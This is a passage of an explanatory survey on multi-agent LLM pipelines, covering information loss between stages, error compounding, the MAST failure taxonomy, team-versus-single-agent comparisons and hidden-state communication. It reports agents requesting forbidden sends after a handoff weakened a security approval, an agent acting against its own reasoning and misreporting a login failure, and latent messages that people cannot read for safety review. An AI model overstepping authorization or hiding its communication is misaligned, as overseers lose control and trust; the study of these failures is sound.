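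On gemma-3-12B, showing the original problem to the condensing stage lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.5 points. Showing it to the solving stage raised accuracy by 23.5 points, compared with 25.0 points when every stage saw it. On all seven models and both sets of problems, it was better to show the problem to the stage after the one that lost information.

In the apple problem, the condensing stage receives a good restatement that includes "twice as many as Ben", but it drops this relation because it is prompted for quantities. Giving that stage the original problem as well would not help, because its prompt would be the same. The solving stage lacks the relation and can get it from the original problem.

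On MATH-500, re-grounding the condensing stage lowered accuracy on all seven models, by 0.5 to 7.0 points. Half a point is one problem in 200, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single figure. On GSM-Hard, it lowered accuracy on only three of the seven. In another pipeline, where information was lost before both candidate stages, re-grounding either one helped about equally.

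Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) also planted a wrong intermediate step and a wrong answer in the first stage's output on 120 GSM-Hard problems, in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. The strict pipeline on Qwen3-14B kept 37% of the accuracy it had without the mistake. Re-grounding only the next stage raised this to 76% and added about 60 tokens per problem to a pipeline that used about 918. Re-grounding further stages didn't help. The incomplete recovery fits Gong and colleagues' finding about models that follow a wrong draft despite having the right evidence.

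Passing on everything the earlier stages wrote did not make up for leaving out the original problem, because the planted mistake was part of that history. Adding an inspector, a stage that checks the messages for errors, did not make up for it either. Accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher when the inspector could read the problem than when it could not. Without the problem, the inspector changed no answers on two of the four models, and on the other two it lowered accuracy by 19 and 13 points in pipelines that had no mistake.

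In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text games with hidden rules and compared two ways of learning them. In one, a single agent plays eight rounds, called lives, and remembers everything. In the other, eight agents play one life each, and each leaves the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models tested, including OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, learned less through notes. By the eighth life, a chain of agents had usually learned about as much as the single agent had after four. This result seems at first to contradict the advice to repair after the loss.

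Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of all earlier lives, while the next player still received only 300 characters. On the ten games with the largest losses, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for another strong model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Giving more to the stage before the interface helped a great deal here, but each note-writer normally works from the previous note, which is already lossy, and so lacks evidence that would show it the rule. In the mathematics pipeline, by contrast, the condensing stage had the whole problem and lacked only an instruction to keep the relationships.

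This also explains why better instructions worked in one study and not in the other. Liu asked the writers to revise the old note, mark what they had verified, and keep a ledger of confirmed and open points. None of these instructions made much difference, because a writer cannot record a rule it has not worked out. A longer note did help, because it had room for raw observations that a later agent could interpret.

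Sometimes a receiver knows what it needs and could ask for it. Chu and Shen tested a case in which one agent has an error code and another has a manual with an entry for each code. With 64 tokens for messages, the pair answered all 100 cases correctly when the manual's holder received the code first, and 74 when it had to send entries without knowing the code. In a strict pipeline the receiver can't ask, because messages only travel forward. Even a receiver that gets everything can make mistakes. When the pair sent a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, the final model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly, and needed a larger reasoning allowance to get all 25.

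### A rule that failed its test

Bu and colleagues also tried to predict which stage of a pipeline would suffer from a lossy message. Their rule was that a stage suffers if it may only write down expressions, but not if it may reason for itself. Before running two new pipelines, they wrote down seven predictions, four of which tested their rule against a simpler one based only on the type of message. Their rule did worse than the simpler one on three of the four, and the fourth test was void.

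One of the new pipelines had two equally condensed messages, one to each kind of stage. The table shows how many points each stage gained on its own when the researchers showed it the problem again.

| Model | Stage that may only write expressions | Stage that may reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 27.0 |
| gemma-3-12B | 9.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 24.5 |
| phi-4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The stage that was free to reason lost more accuracy on every model, the reverse of the prediction. That stage also solves the problem, so the loss may simply occur where most of the reasoning happens, but this pipeline cannot separate the two explanations. In the other new pipeline, every message should have contained enough for the next stage, so the rule predicted no loss. Three of the four models still lost between 6.0 and 10.5 points, and on the fourth, showing the problem again lowered accuracy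 by 8.5 points.

A builder therefore can't reliably find the weak interface by reading the prompts. Bu and colleagues recommend re-grounding one stage at a time and measuring what changes.

Their appendices show how far the study moved from its original plan. The registered plan included a program that would read a pipeline's prompts and choose which stages to re-ground, but the researchers withdrew that claim in September, a month after the experiments had finished. They had also predicted that messages which keep the relationships would carry no tax, but in one cell such a pipeline lost 34.0 points. They disclose all this in detail, including that the plan listed "the decomposition tax, measured" among the claims it would not support. This history casts little doubt on the tax itself, which is a simple, large difference, but it casts more doubt on the finer claims about what causes it.

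### Newer models

Three of the models belong to a newer group, which the researchers analysed separately. The table shows their accuracy on MATH-500 with the main pipeline, beside that of the older gemma-3-12B.

| Model | Strict pipeline | Every stage re-grounded | Single call | Tax in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% | 40.5 |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% | 37.0 |
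| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% | 22.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 10.0 |

The three newer models lost 23.2 points on average, compared with 33.8 for three older models the researchers had chosen. With every stage re-grounded, the newer models came within 3.5 to 5.5 points of a single call, so most of their loss in the strict pipeline occurred at the interfaces between stages. Re-grounding the stage after the loss was also still the better choice for all three.

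The causes of the tax seem to have changed, however. For most of the older models, the message's content mattered more than whether the next stage could reason. For gemma-4-12B, the message accounted for 1.3 points and the restriction on reasoning for 14.3. Bu and colleagues had predicted that the pattern would stay the same, but the prediction failed both of their tests.

All of these are small models by current standards. Liu's experiment suggests that larger models still lose information between agents, but on harder tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing through the notes in games it learned within two lives, and lost the most in games where it needed several lives or never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra lost 19% of what it would have learned with a full memory.

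### Outside mathematics

Bu and colleagues have little evidence beyond mathematics. On LastLetter, the one other task they could measure cleanly, the tax was lower than on MATH-500 in all four comparisons, but these covered only two models. They had to drop MMLU, a multiple-choice test, because the condensing stage removed the answer options, so the last stage had no letters to choose from.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, found a similar loss in simulated office work. In one of their tasks, a reviewer notes that nobody has given the security approval needed to send a document to an outside company. The handoff to the next agent still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality to complete later, and that agent asks to send the document. As in the apple problem, the handoff keeps the facts but loses the connection between them, here the rule that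 the document can't be sent without approval.

No agent asked for a forbidden action when the handoff stated the restriction in full, but 60.8% did when it left the approval for the next agent to sort out. The researchers prompted the model to produce each kind of handoff, so these rates show the effect each kind can have, not how often it occurs. The researchers also told the next agent not to let caveats alone stop it.

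Restoring the full statement to 64 damaged handoffs (that work must stop, what is missing, who can approve it and what to do in the meantime) reduced requests for forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Telling the agent to check its authorization reduced them to 1.6%, but the handoff stayed damaged, so another agent reading it without that instruction would still be misled.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build AI applications, gives some idea of how often such losses happen when no one induces them. It traced failures in a system where a coordinating agent delegates the coding to another agent through two free-text fields. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the coordinator had the name of a required data field but never passed it on. The true share is probably higher, because a detail that arrived after the code was written counted as a coding error instead. If the coordinator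 paraphrases a name, the coding agent cannot recover the original, so copying such names word for word or passing them as structured data would be an easy precaution.

Bu and colleagues' preprint measures the tax in close to the worst case. Each stage of their strict pipeline sees only the previous stage's output, without the original problem or any earlier outputs. They note in the companion study that no widely used agent framework works this way by default. AutoGen, for example, carries the message history forward. They also wrote the main pipelines by hand, and tuning the prompts, as DSPy does, might well produce a first stage that keeps the relationships. The preprint is still under review, and its code and data are available only on request, so independent confirmation may take some time.

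## How errors spread in teams of agents: the MAST failure study

The decomposition tax measures what is lost at the interfaces between stages. Each stage can also make its own mistakes, which later stages may treat as fact. Small error rates add up quickly across stages.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a pipeline has n stages, each of which does its job correctly with probability p. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake in one stage makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that every stage is right is then

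pⁿ

If each of ten stages is correct 95% of the time, all ten are correct in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The other 40% or so contain at least one mistake, even though each stage looks reliable on its own.

Now add a checker after every stage. It catches a share c of the errors, never rejects correct work and allows one retry. A stage ends up right if its first attempt was right, or if the first was wrong, the checker noticed and the second was right:

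p + (1 − p)cp

With p = 0.95 and c = 0.8, this comes to 0.988, and the probability that ten such stages are all right is about 0.89. If the same checker ran only at the end, and the whole pipeline was rerun once when it found an error, the probability would be about 0.79. That would also use more compute, because about a third of runs would repeat all ten stages. Both figures assume that the checker never rejects correct work. If it wrongly sent back a tenth of it, 0.89 would fall to 0.84.

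Real pipelines differ from this model because their errors are correlated. Suppose one customer email in twenty is so confused that every stage gets it wrong, while every stage handles the rest correctly. Each stage is right 95% of the time, and so is the whole pipeline, so pⁿ underestimates its reliability. When a stage's errors are correlated with its checker's, the pipeline is less reliable than it would be if they were independent, because the checker misses the same mistakes the stage makes. Retries have the same weakness. In the apple problem, the second stage isn't given the relation between Ana's number and Ben's, so a second attempt is no more likely to succeed.

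Later stages also sometimes correct mistakes made in earlier ones. The formula treats any mistake as fatal, but the strict pipeline in which Bu and colleagues planted a mistake still kept 37% of its accuracy. A pipeline can also fail when every stage has done its job. In PromptChainer's story about Morris, two paragraphs were each reasonable but contradicted each other. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, concludes from similar cases in other fields that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

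### Reading the records of seven systems

The formula doesn't identify the mistakes. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues read the records of seven open-source multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles work on a task by exchanging messages. ChatDev and MetaGPT, for example, imitate software companies. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. The researchers measured failure rates of 41% to 87% for six of the systems, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3. Only ChatDev and MetaGPT were tested on the same programming tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank all six.

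A trace is the complete record of a run, and the traces in the study averaged more than 15,000 lines. Expert annotators read over 150 traces from five of the systems, each spending more than 20 hours. They noted whatever went wrong, without a prepared list of errors, and then grouped their notes into types of failure.

Three annotators then independently labelled five traces to test whether the definitions were clear. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for the agreement expected by chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.24, so the team merged, split and rewrote the definitions. Agreement then rose to 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five traces, and was 0.79 on two systems the team had held back until then.

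The result is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which has 14 failure modes in three categories. The shares in the table are of all the failures found, not of runs, and come from the April 2025 version, which covered just over 200 traces.

| Category | Most common modes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | Repeating finished steps (17.1%), disobeying the task (11.0%), not knowing when to stop (9.8%) | 41.8% |
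| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (14.0%), not asking for clarification (11.7%), drifting off the task (7.2%) | 36.9% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early (7.8%), checking too little or not at all (6.8%), checking wrongly (6.7%) | 21.3% |

Cemri and colleagues later enlarged the collection to 1,642 traces, and the shares became about 44%, 32% and 24%. OpenAI's o1 language model assigned most of the labels. On a small set that people also labelled, it found 77% of the failures they marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs. The published dataset, *MAD*, includes only 19 traces from the human agreement study. The list of failure modes is therefore better supported than the percentages.

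A single agent can also repeat steps or act against its own reasoning, the two most common failure modes in the study. Cemri and colleagues labeled failures in teams of agents but not in comparable single-agent runs, so their study does not establish how much of what goes wrong teamwork causes.

The failure modes closest to the decomposition tax are rare. Withholding information accounts for 1.7% of failures and ignoring another agent's input for 0.2%. One reason may be that omissions are hard to spot in a trace, since the reader has to know what the message should have contained. In one AppWorld example, a supervisor tells the phone agent to log in with an email address and password. The phone agent reads in the documentation that the username is the account's phone number, but logs in with the email address anyway. It reports only that the credentials are incorrect and asks for the right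 ones. The supervisor never learns what is wrong, and the attempts keep failing.

The mix of failures also depends on how a team is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that each keep a private context. Three MAST modes, including step repetition, the most common in the table, are missing from its classification because they require a shared process. The classification also includes new modes, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs.

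### Checkers and what the fixes achieved

Systems with a dedicated checking stage, such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, generally had fewer failures than the others, but their checks were often superficial. ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed every round of review and still accepted invalid moves, because the reviewing agent checked whether the code compiled and had comments but didn't test it against the rules of chess. In terms of the arithmetic, c was high for missing comments and close to zero for illegal moves.

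Cemri and colleagues tried two fixes on ChatDev, keeping the model and the user's prompts the same. Rewriting the agents' role descriptions raised the success rate by 9.4 points. Adding another check that compared the program with the task's goals raised it by 15.6 points on a set of programming tasks, but ChatDev still failed on more than half of them.

Clearer instructions from the user didn't prevent failures. When asked for a standard daily Wordle game, a word puzzle, ChatDev wrote one with a small fixed list of words. The researchers then specified that there should be no fixed list, but ChatDev used one again and introduced new errors. They conclude that better models alone won't make such systems reliable, because many failures come from the system's design. Their fixes show that design matters, but they ran the same model before and after each fix, so the results don't show whether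 a better model would also prevent these failures.

Formatting errors are much easier to catch. *MASLab* (2025), which presents a shared codebase for comparing multi-agent methods, reports on AgentVerse, a system that first asks a model to recruit a set number of agents and list them in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-parameter model, 57% of AgentVerse's failures on a set of mathematics problems were formatting errors that prevented it from giving any final answer. Ordinary code can detect nearly all such errors with very little computation, so a builder should check form in code and save the checks that need more computation for content.

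Checkers can also do harm. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases from an experiment in which agents estimated probabilities. In one, agents criticised each other's estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In another, a sequential pipeline gave a confident probability because later stages never checked whether the earlier stages' evidence had any substance. These are single cases, but the second resembles what Gong and colleagues measured when a model read another's draft.

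All of these checks look for unintentional errors. A checker's c on those errors is weak evidence of how well it would catch code that someone wrote to get past it.

### Google's comparison of five architectures

MAST describes failures but doesn't test whether a team does better than one agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study led by Google researchers, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

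- In an independent team, agents work separately, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and reviews and combines the results.
- In a decentralized team, all the agents debate with one another until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets agents exchange some messages directly.

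The teams and the single agent had the same tools, task prompts and total number of steps. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how much higher or lower the rates of two of the teams were, relative to it.

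| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyst's questions) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
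| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Averaged over all teams and benchmarks, the change was −0.3%, so whether a team helps depends almost entirely on the task. Financial questions divide naturally among agents. One can research regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent searched the sources one after another and covered too little.

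In PlanCraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. The single agent crafts a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work. The team's messages used up steps that the single agent could spend on the task.

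Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This fits their results on software bugs, but their data include exceptions. On Workbench, where the single agent was well above 45%, the decentralized team did 5.6% better. On Terminal-Bench, where it was well below, the independent team barely gained and the centralized team did much worse. The last two benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences on them may be noise.

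### What "17 times more errors" means

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by a factor of 4.4. They attribute the difference to the centralized teams' orchestrator, which caught mistakes before it combined the results. The 17.2 figure does not mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often as one agent.

The single agent failed on about half of all tasks, so no team could fail more than about twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general bound. Suppose n agents each do one subtask, each goes wrong independently with probability p, and one surviving error makes the result wrong. The team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np, so it fails at most n times as often as one agent. If a central agent detects a share d of the errors, p falls to p(1 −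 d) and the bound to n(1 − d). Kim and colleagues' teams had at most four agents, so under this bound they would fail at most four times as often as one agent.

The 17.2 is instead an estimate, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues also define a task-level factor, the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. For instance, the independent teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average and the single agent on 46.6%, so the teams' error rate was about 1.2 times as high.

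The trace-level factor also explains little of the teams' performance. The revised study used a regression, a statistical model that predicts success from properties of the task, the AI model and the team. In it, the factor had no significant effect once other measures of coordination were included. The full regression explained about 37% of the variation in performance in data held out from the fit, while a simpler version using only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. The regression did better at choosing an architecture. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a rule based on capability alone.

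The revision also weakened an earlier pattern. On the original four benchmarks, coordination overhead appeared to hurt significantly more on tasks with many tools. With the two benchmarks added in 2026, the effect is in the same direction but is no longer statistically significant. The main finding, that teams help on tasks that split into separate parts and hurt on sequential ones, doesn't depend on the regression.

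### Cognition's case against multi-agent systems

Six months before the Google study, two companies that build agents published seemingly opposite advice. One was Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, its co-founder Yan (2025) describes an agent that splits the job of building a clone of the game Flappy Bird between two subagents. The first is asked for a moving background with green pipes, but misunderstands and makes one that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second is asked for a bird and makes one that moves nothing like the bird in the game. A third agent then has to combine them.

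Yan argues that repeating the original task to both subagents, as in re-grounding, doesn't solve this, because a real task usually comes out of a long conversation and several tool calls, and any detail in these can affect how to read it. His first principle is therefore to share the full trace, not just individual messages. But even two subagents with the same history can choose different visual styles, because neither sees what the other is doing. His second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results".

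The second point goes further than MAST or pⁿ. Each subagent may do its own job well, so a checker that looks at one piece at a time may find nothing to reject. Yan's default is a single agent that works in sequence in one continuous context. If the context gets too long, another model compresses the history, which he admits is hard to get right.

He gives an example from 2024, when many models were bad at producing code edits in the required format. Builders had a large model explain the change in words and a small one rewrite the file, but the small model often misread the explanation because of slight ambiguities. By 2025, one model more often did both in a single step.

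### Anthropic's case for them

The day after Yan's post, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) described a feature that answers research questions. A lead agent plans the work and saves its plan outside the context window in case the context is cut. It then starts subagents, usually three to five, which search at the same time, each in its own context, and report back. The lead agent decides whether more research is needed, and at the end a separate agent matches claims to sources.

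On Anthropic's internal research test, this system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. It used Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system found the members by dividing up the companies, while the single agent failed with slow, sequential searches.

Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to using more tokens. Its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain doesn't contradict the small gains Kim and colleagues found on the related BrowseComp-Plus, because they gave the team and the single agent equal budgets. A company can use Anthropic's figure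 to help decide whether to pay for a team, but the figure doesn't show whether a team uses the same budget better, which Kim and colleagues tested.

Anthropic reported problems much like Yan's. When the lead agent gave short, vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic kept the subagents and gave them better instructions, with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for each task.

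Its post also warns that errors compound in agents that run for a long time. Because starting again after every failure is expensive, the system saves checkpoints and resumes from where the error occurred. Tracing full runs helped the engineers find out why agents missed obvious information, but human testers were the ones who noticed that early versions chose content farms (websites built to rank well in searches) over better sources.

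The companies disagreed less than the titles suggest. Anthropic wrote that most coding is a poor fit for such teams because agents can do less of it in parallel. Yan accepted subagents that only answer questions, as those in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code did at the time. One agent's web search doesn't interfere with another's, whereas two agents editing a program can easily make incompatible choices.

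### What has changed since 2025

In April 2026, Yan reported in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent designs now work at Cognition, as long as one agent does all the writing and the others give advice. He still considers unstructured groups of agents negotiating with one another mostly a distraction.

The most useful of these designs uses a reviewer. Devin writes a proposed change to a program, a separate agent called Devin Review looks for bugs in it, and the two go back and forth before a person sees the result. The reviewer finds two bugs per change on average, and about 58% of them are severe. These are the company's figures for its own product, and they don't include the bugs the reviewer misses, so they don't give a value for c. They do show that a model checking work done by the same model can find a good many errors.

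Yan found that this works best when the two agents share no context beforehand, which seems to contradict his principle from 2025. His explanation is that a model makes worse decisions as its context fills up, and the coding agent may have been working for hours. The reviewer starts fresh and has to work out what the code does by reading it, so it can question things the coder took for granted, including a user's mistaken request for something insecure.

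This also seems to conflict with the result for Bu and colleagues' inspector, which was far less accurate when it could not read the original problem. But that inspector had only a short message to examine, while Devin's reviewer has the code itself and can look up more. Devin also uses the user's instructions after the review to decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on.

Another design lets a cheaper model ask a stronger one for advice. It worked poorly with Cognition's small model, SWE-1.5, which was not good at recognising when it needed help. It worked better with two strong models, Claude and GPT, each taking the subtasks it was better at. Cognition has also begun to let one Devin divide a large job among other Devins. The managing agent tended to give overly detailed instructions about code it did not know well, and agents assumed their subagents knew things they had never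 been told.

Anthropic has similarly launched a test version of a feature that lets its smaller models consult its larger ones, according to Yan, and has had a large group of agents write a C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions, in about 100,000 lines. Yan finds such demonstrations exciting but points out that they have a simple, verifiable criterion for success, which most real software lacks. Automatic tests come close to the reliable checker assumed in the arithmetic. There is usually no such test for a choice of visual style or a customer's refund.

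## Models that exchange hidden states instead of text

The agents described so far communicate in text. The sender writes a message one token at a time, and the receiver has to process it before using it. Since 2025, several research groups have tried skipping the message and passing the receiver the numbers that the sending model computed while reading.

### What a key-value cache holds

A language model turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through many layers. Each layer adjusts the list using information from earlier tokens, and the list a layer outputs is called a hidden state.

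Each layer computes two more lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The key works like a label, and the value holds the information that later tokens can take from the token. When the model processes a new token, it compares it with all the earlier keys and mixes the corresponding values, giving more weight to better matches. Earlier keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again.

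Suppose the shop in the refund example used one model to read the customer's email and another to draft the refund. If the models exchange text, the first writes a summary and the second computes keys and values for that summary. When the first model hands over its cache instead, the second receives keys and values for the email itself and can start drafting.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025, *Cache-to-Cache*) timed text messages and cache conversion with two very small models. Answering a question took 1,596 milliseconds with a text message, including 1,312 for the sender to write about 80 tokens. Converting the cache instead took 90 milliseconds, which cut the total to 445 milliseconds.

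The cache entries for a piece of text can also hold information from the text before it. Fu and colleagues had a model read worked examples before each question, then deleted the cache entries for the examples. The model got 62.3% of the questions right, compared with 58.4% when it read them without examples, because the examples had changed the entries for the questions.

### Cache-to-Cache: a trained connector for each pair of models

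In Cache-to-Cache, both models read the question. A small neural network, the fuser, takes the two caches and computes a correction to the receiver's cache, layer by layer:

new cache = receiver's cache + F(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

A gate on each layer can switch the correction off. Fu and colleagues trained only the fuser, using 500,000 samples of general training text. The models can differ in size and family (the study connected Qwen models with Llama and Gemma models), but each pair needs its own fuser. The receiver still has to read the question itself.

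The benchmarks were four sets of multiple-choice questions covering general knowledge, elementary science, harder science and general knowledge in Chinese. Across three senders, Cache-to-Cache averaged 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than text messages and was 1.5 to 14.4 times as fast. The largest speed-up came with a sender that often failed to follow its instructions and took several seconds to write each message.

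The table shows where the gain came from for one of the senders, with Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver. The figures are averages over the four benchmarks.

| Setup | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after further training | 41.5% |
| Text message from the other model | 42.6% |
| Cache from a copy of the receiver | 46.4% |
| Cache from the other model | 48.0% |

Most of the improvement remained when a copy of the receiver replaced the other model, so the trained fuser contributed more than the second model's knowledge. The comparison with text is also uneven, since nobody trained the models to write or use better messages. Still, when Fu and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, text messages lowered the receiver's accuracy on general knowledge by 6.3 points, while Cache-to-Cache raised it by 5.1.

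### LatentMAS: a team that writes only its final answer

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that removes text from the agents' reasoning as well as from their messages. It has a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, and only the solver writes text. Normally a model uses its last hidden state to choose a token, then turns the token back into numbers for the next step. LatentMAS's first three agents skip the token and feed the hidden state back in after a fixed conversion. Each does this for a few dozen steps, then passes its whole cache to the next agent, which adds it in front of its own.

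The system needs no training because the conversion uses the model's existing weights. It requires agents whose layers have the same shape, and in the main tests every agent in a team ran the same model. Zou and colleagues suggested a trained adapter to connect different models but did not build one.

The LatentMAS paper tests the method on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming, using Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. It reports an average accuracy gain over teams that exchange text of 2.8% when the agents work in sequence and 4.6% when several specialists report to a summarizer. LatentMAS cut output tokens by 71% in the first arrangement and 84% in the second, and ran about four times as fast as the text teams. The 14.6% in the paper's abstract is the gain over a single model.

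The individual results are more modest. On the six easier benchmarks, the sequential team's gain over text averaged about 1.4 points across 18 comparisons, and text was ahead in four. Most of the gain came from the two programming benchmarks. The two competition mathematics tests have 30 problems each, so a gain of 3.3 points is one more problem solved. LatentMAS was more accurate than a single model but usually slower.

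Passing caches may not be what helps. Zou and colleagues tested agents that reasoned in text but handed over caches, and they scored below the all-text team on all three benchmarks. Agents that reasoned in hidden states but passed on short text messages did worse still. Only agents that both reasoned in hidden states and handed over caches beat the all-text team.

In one example, LatentMAS avoided an error that the text team made. Thirty bees leave a hive, 15 return, 60 more leave, and then every bee still out comes back. The problem is to find how many come back at the end. In the text team, the refiner wrote that the 60 don't count, and the solver answered 15. LatentMAS gave the correct answer, 75. The researchers chose this single example, but it resembles the failure Gong and colleagues measured, in which a model adopts a wrong conclusion from another model's message.

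### Connecting unlike models

Much of the 2026 work aims to avoid rereading. When a conversation moves from a small model to a larger one, the larger model has to process everything again. In the NVIDIA study *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026) converted the small model's cache with a simple linear formula, fitted in about an hour on 500 short texts. Converting the cache was 2.7 to 25 times as fast as rereading. On four pairs of models from the same family, the larger model kept 73% to 98% of its usual accuracy, but the pair that kept 73% overall kept only 18% on school mathematics problems. On two other pairs, the larger model kept 42% and 44%, which is little better than guessing on most of the tests.

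Models from different families divide text differently. Qwen3 treats "unbelievable" as one token and Ministral 3 splits it into three, so the fifth entry in one model's cache may belong to a different word from the fifth entry in the other's. In *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs*, Yun, Lim and colleagues (2026) matched tokens by where they end in the text, then converted the cache so that the receiver's attention would behave as if the receiver had read the text. With an input of 32,000 tokens, one such transfer was 10.7 times as fast as having the receiver process the text itself.

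The receiver was less accurate with the converted cache than with the text in 47 of 54 comparisons. In six of the seven exceptions, the sender was the largest of the three models, which suggests that a stronger model's reading of the text can sometimes make up for the accuracy lost in conversion. In a separate test where agents had to pool scattered information over 15 rounds, caches did about as well as text (30.6% against 29.2%).

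Two other approaches need less conversion. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) sends last-layer hidden states through a small trained adapter. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends two models' caches without any training, but the caches must have the same dimensions, and the tests used only models that split text into the same tokens.

A text message can go to almost any stage, including a database program or a member of staff, but a cache can go only to a language model whose internals the builder can access, and usually only to one the builder has prepared for it. The cache is also large. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, used about 279 megabytes of cache per question with a 4-billion-parameter model.

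### Attempts to read the messages

*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, lists readability as the main advantage of text, because people need it for debugging and safety review. Zou and colleagues tried to restore readability with a "debug mode", in which each agent produces its hidden-state reasoning as usual and also writes a text response from the same context. Only the hidden states go to the next agent, and a person can read the text.

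A manual check covered 100 mathematics problems. The text was right in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and wrong in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong. But the text is a second attempt at the same task, not a translation of the message. A hard problem would make both attempts fail, so this agreement is weak evidence about what the message contained.

Both attempts went wrong in the same way on one problem, in which a doll costs as much as three action figures "and one red car costs 4 dollars". The refiner's text added the price of a car to the price of the doll, and the solver's total was too high by exactly $4. The text may have reflected the message, or the same model may have misread an awkward sentence twice.

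In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) ran LatentMAS on one problem but gave the receiver a message that the sender had produced for a different problem. Any gain that remains after this swap can't come from information about the problem being solved. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with sending no message.

| Model and benchmark | Own message | Message from another problem | Part that depends on the right message |
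|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |

On MATH-500, more than half of the gain survived the swap. A message about the wrong problem perhaps helps by changing how the receiver works, for instance by making it reason longer. The samples were small (60 and 40 problems on MATH-500, each run once), and the 1.9 points are not distinguishable from zero. The experiment is worth repeating on other systems, because accuracy alone would have made all 15 points look like the result of communication. It measures whether a message's content matters, but a person still can't tell from it what the content was.

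Looking for patterns in the hidden states hasn't revealed much either. *HyLaT* (2026), which combines text with hidden-state messages, found that the messages cluster by subject area, which shows only roughly what a message is about. Its other evidence is attention patterns, which the paper cautions are not causal explanations.

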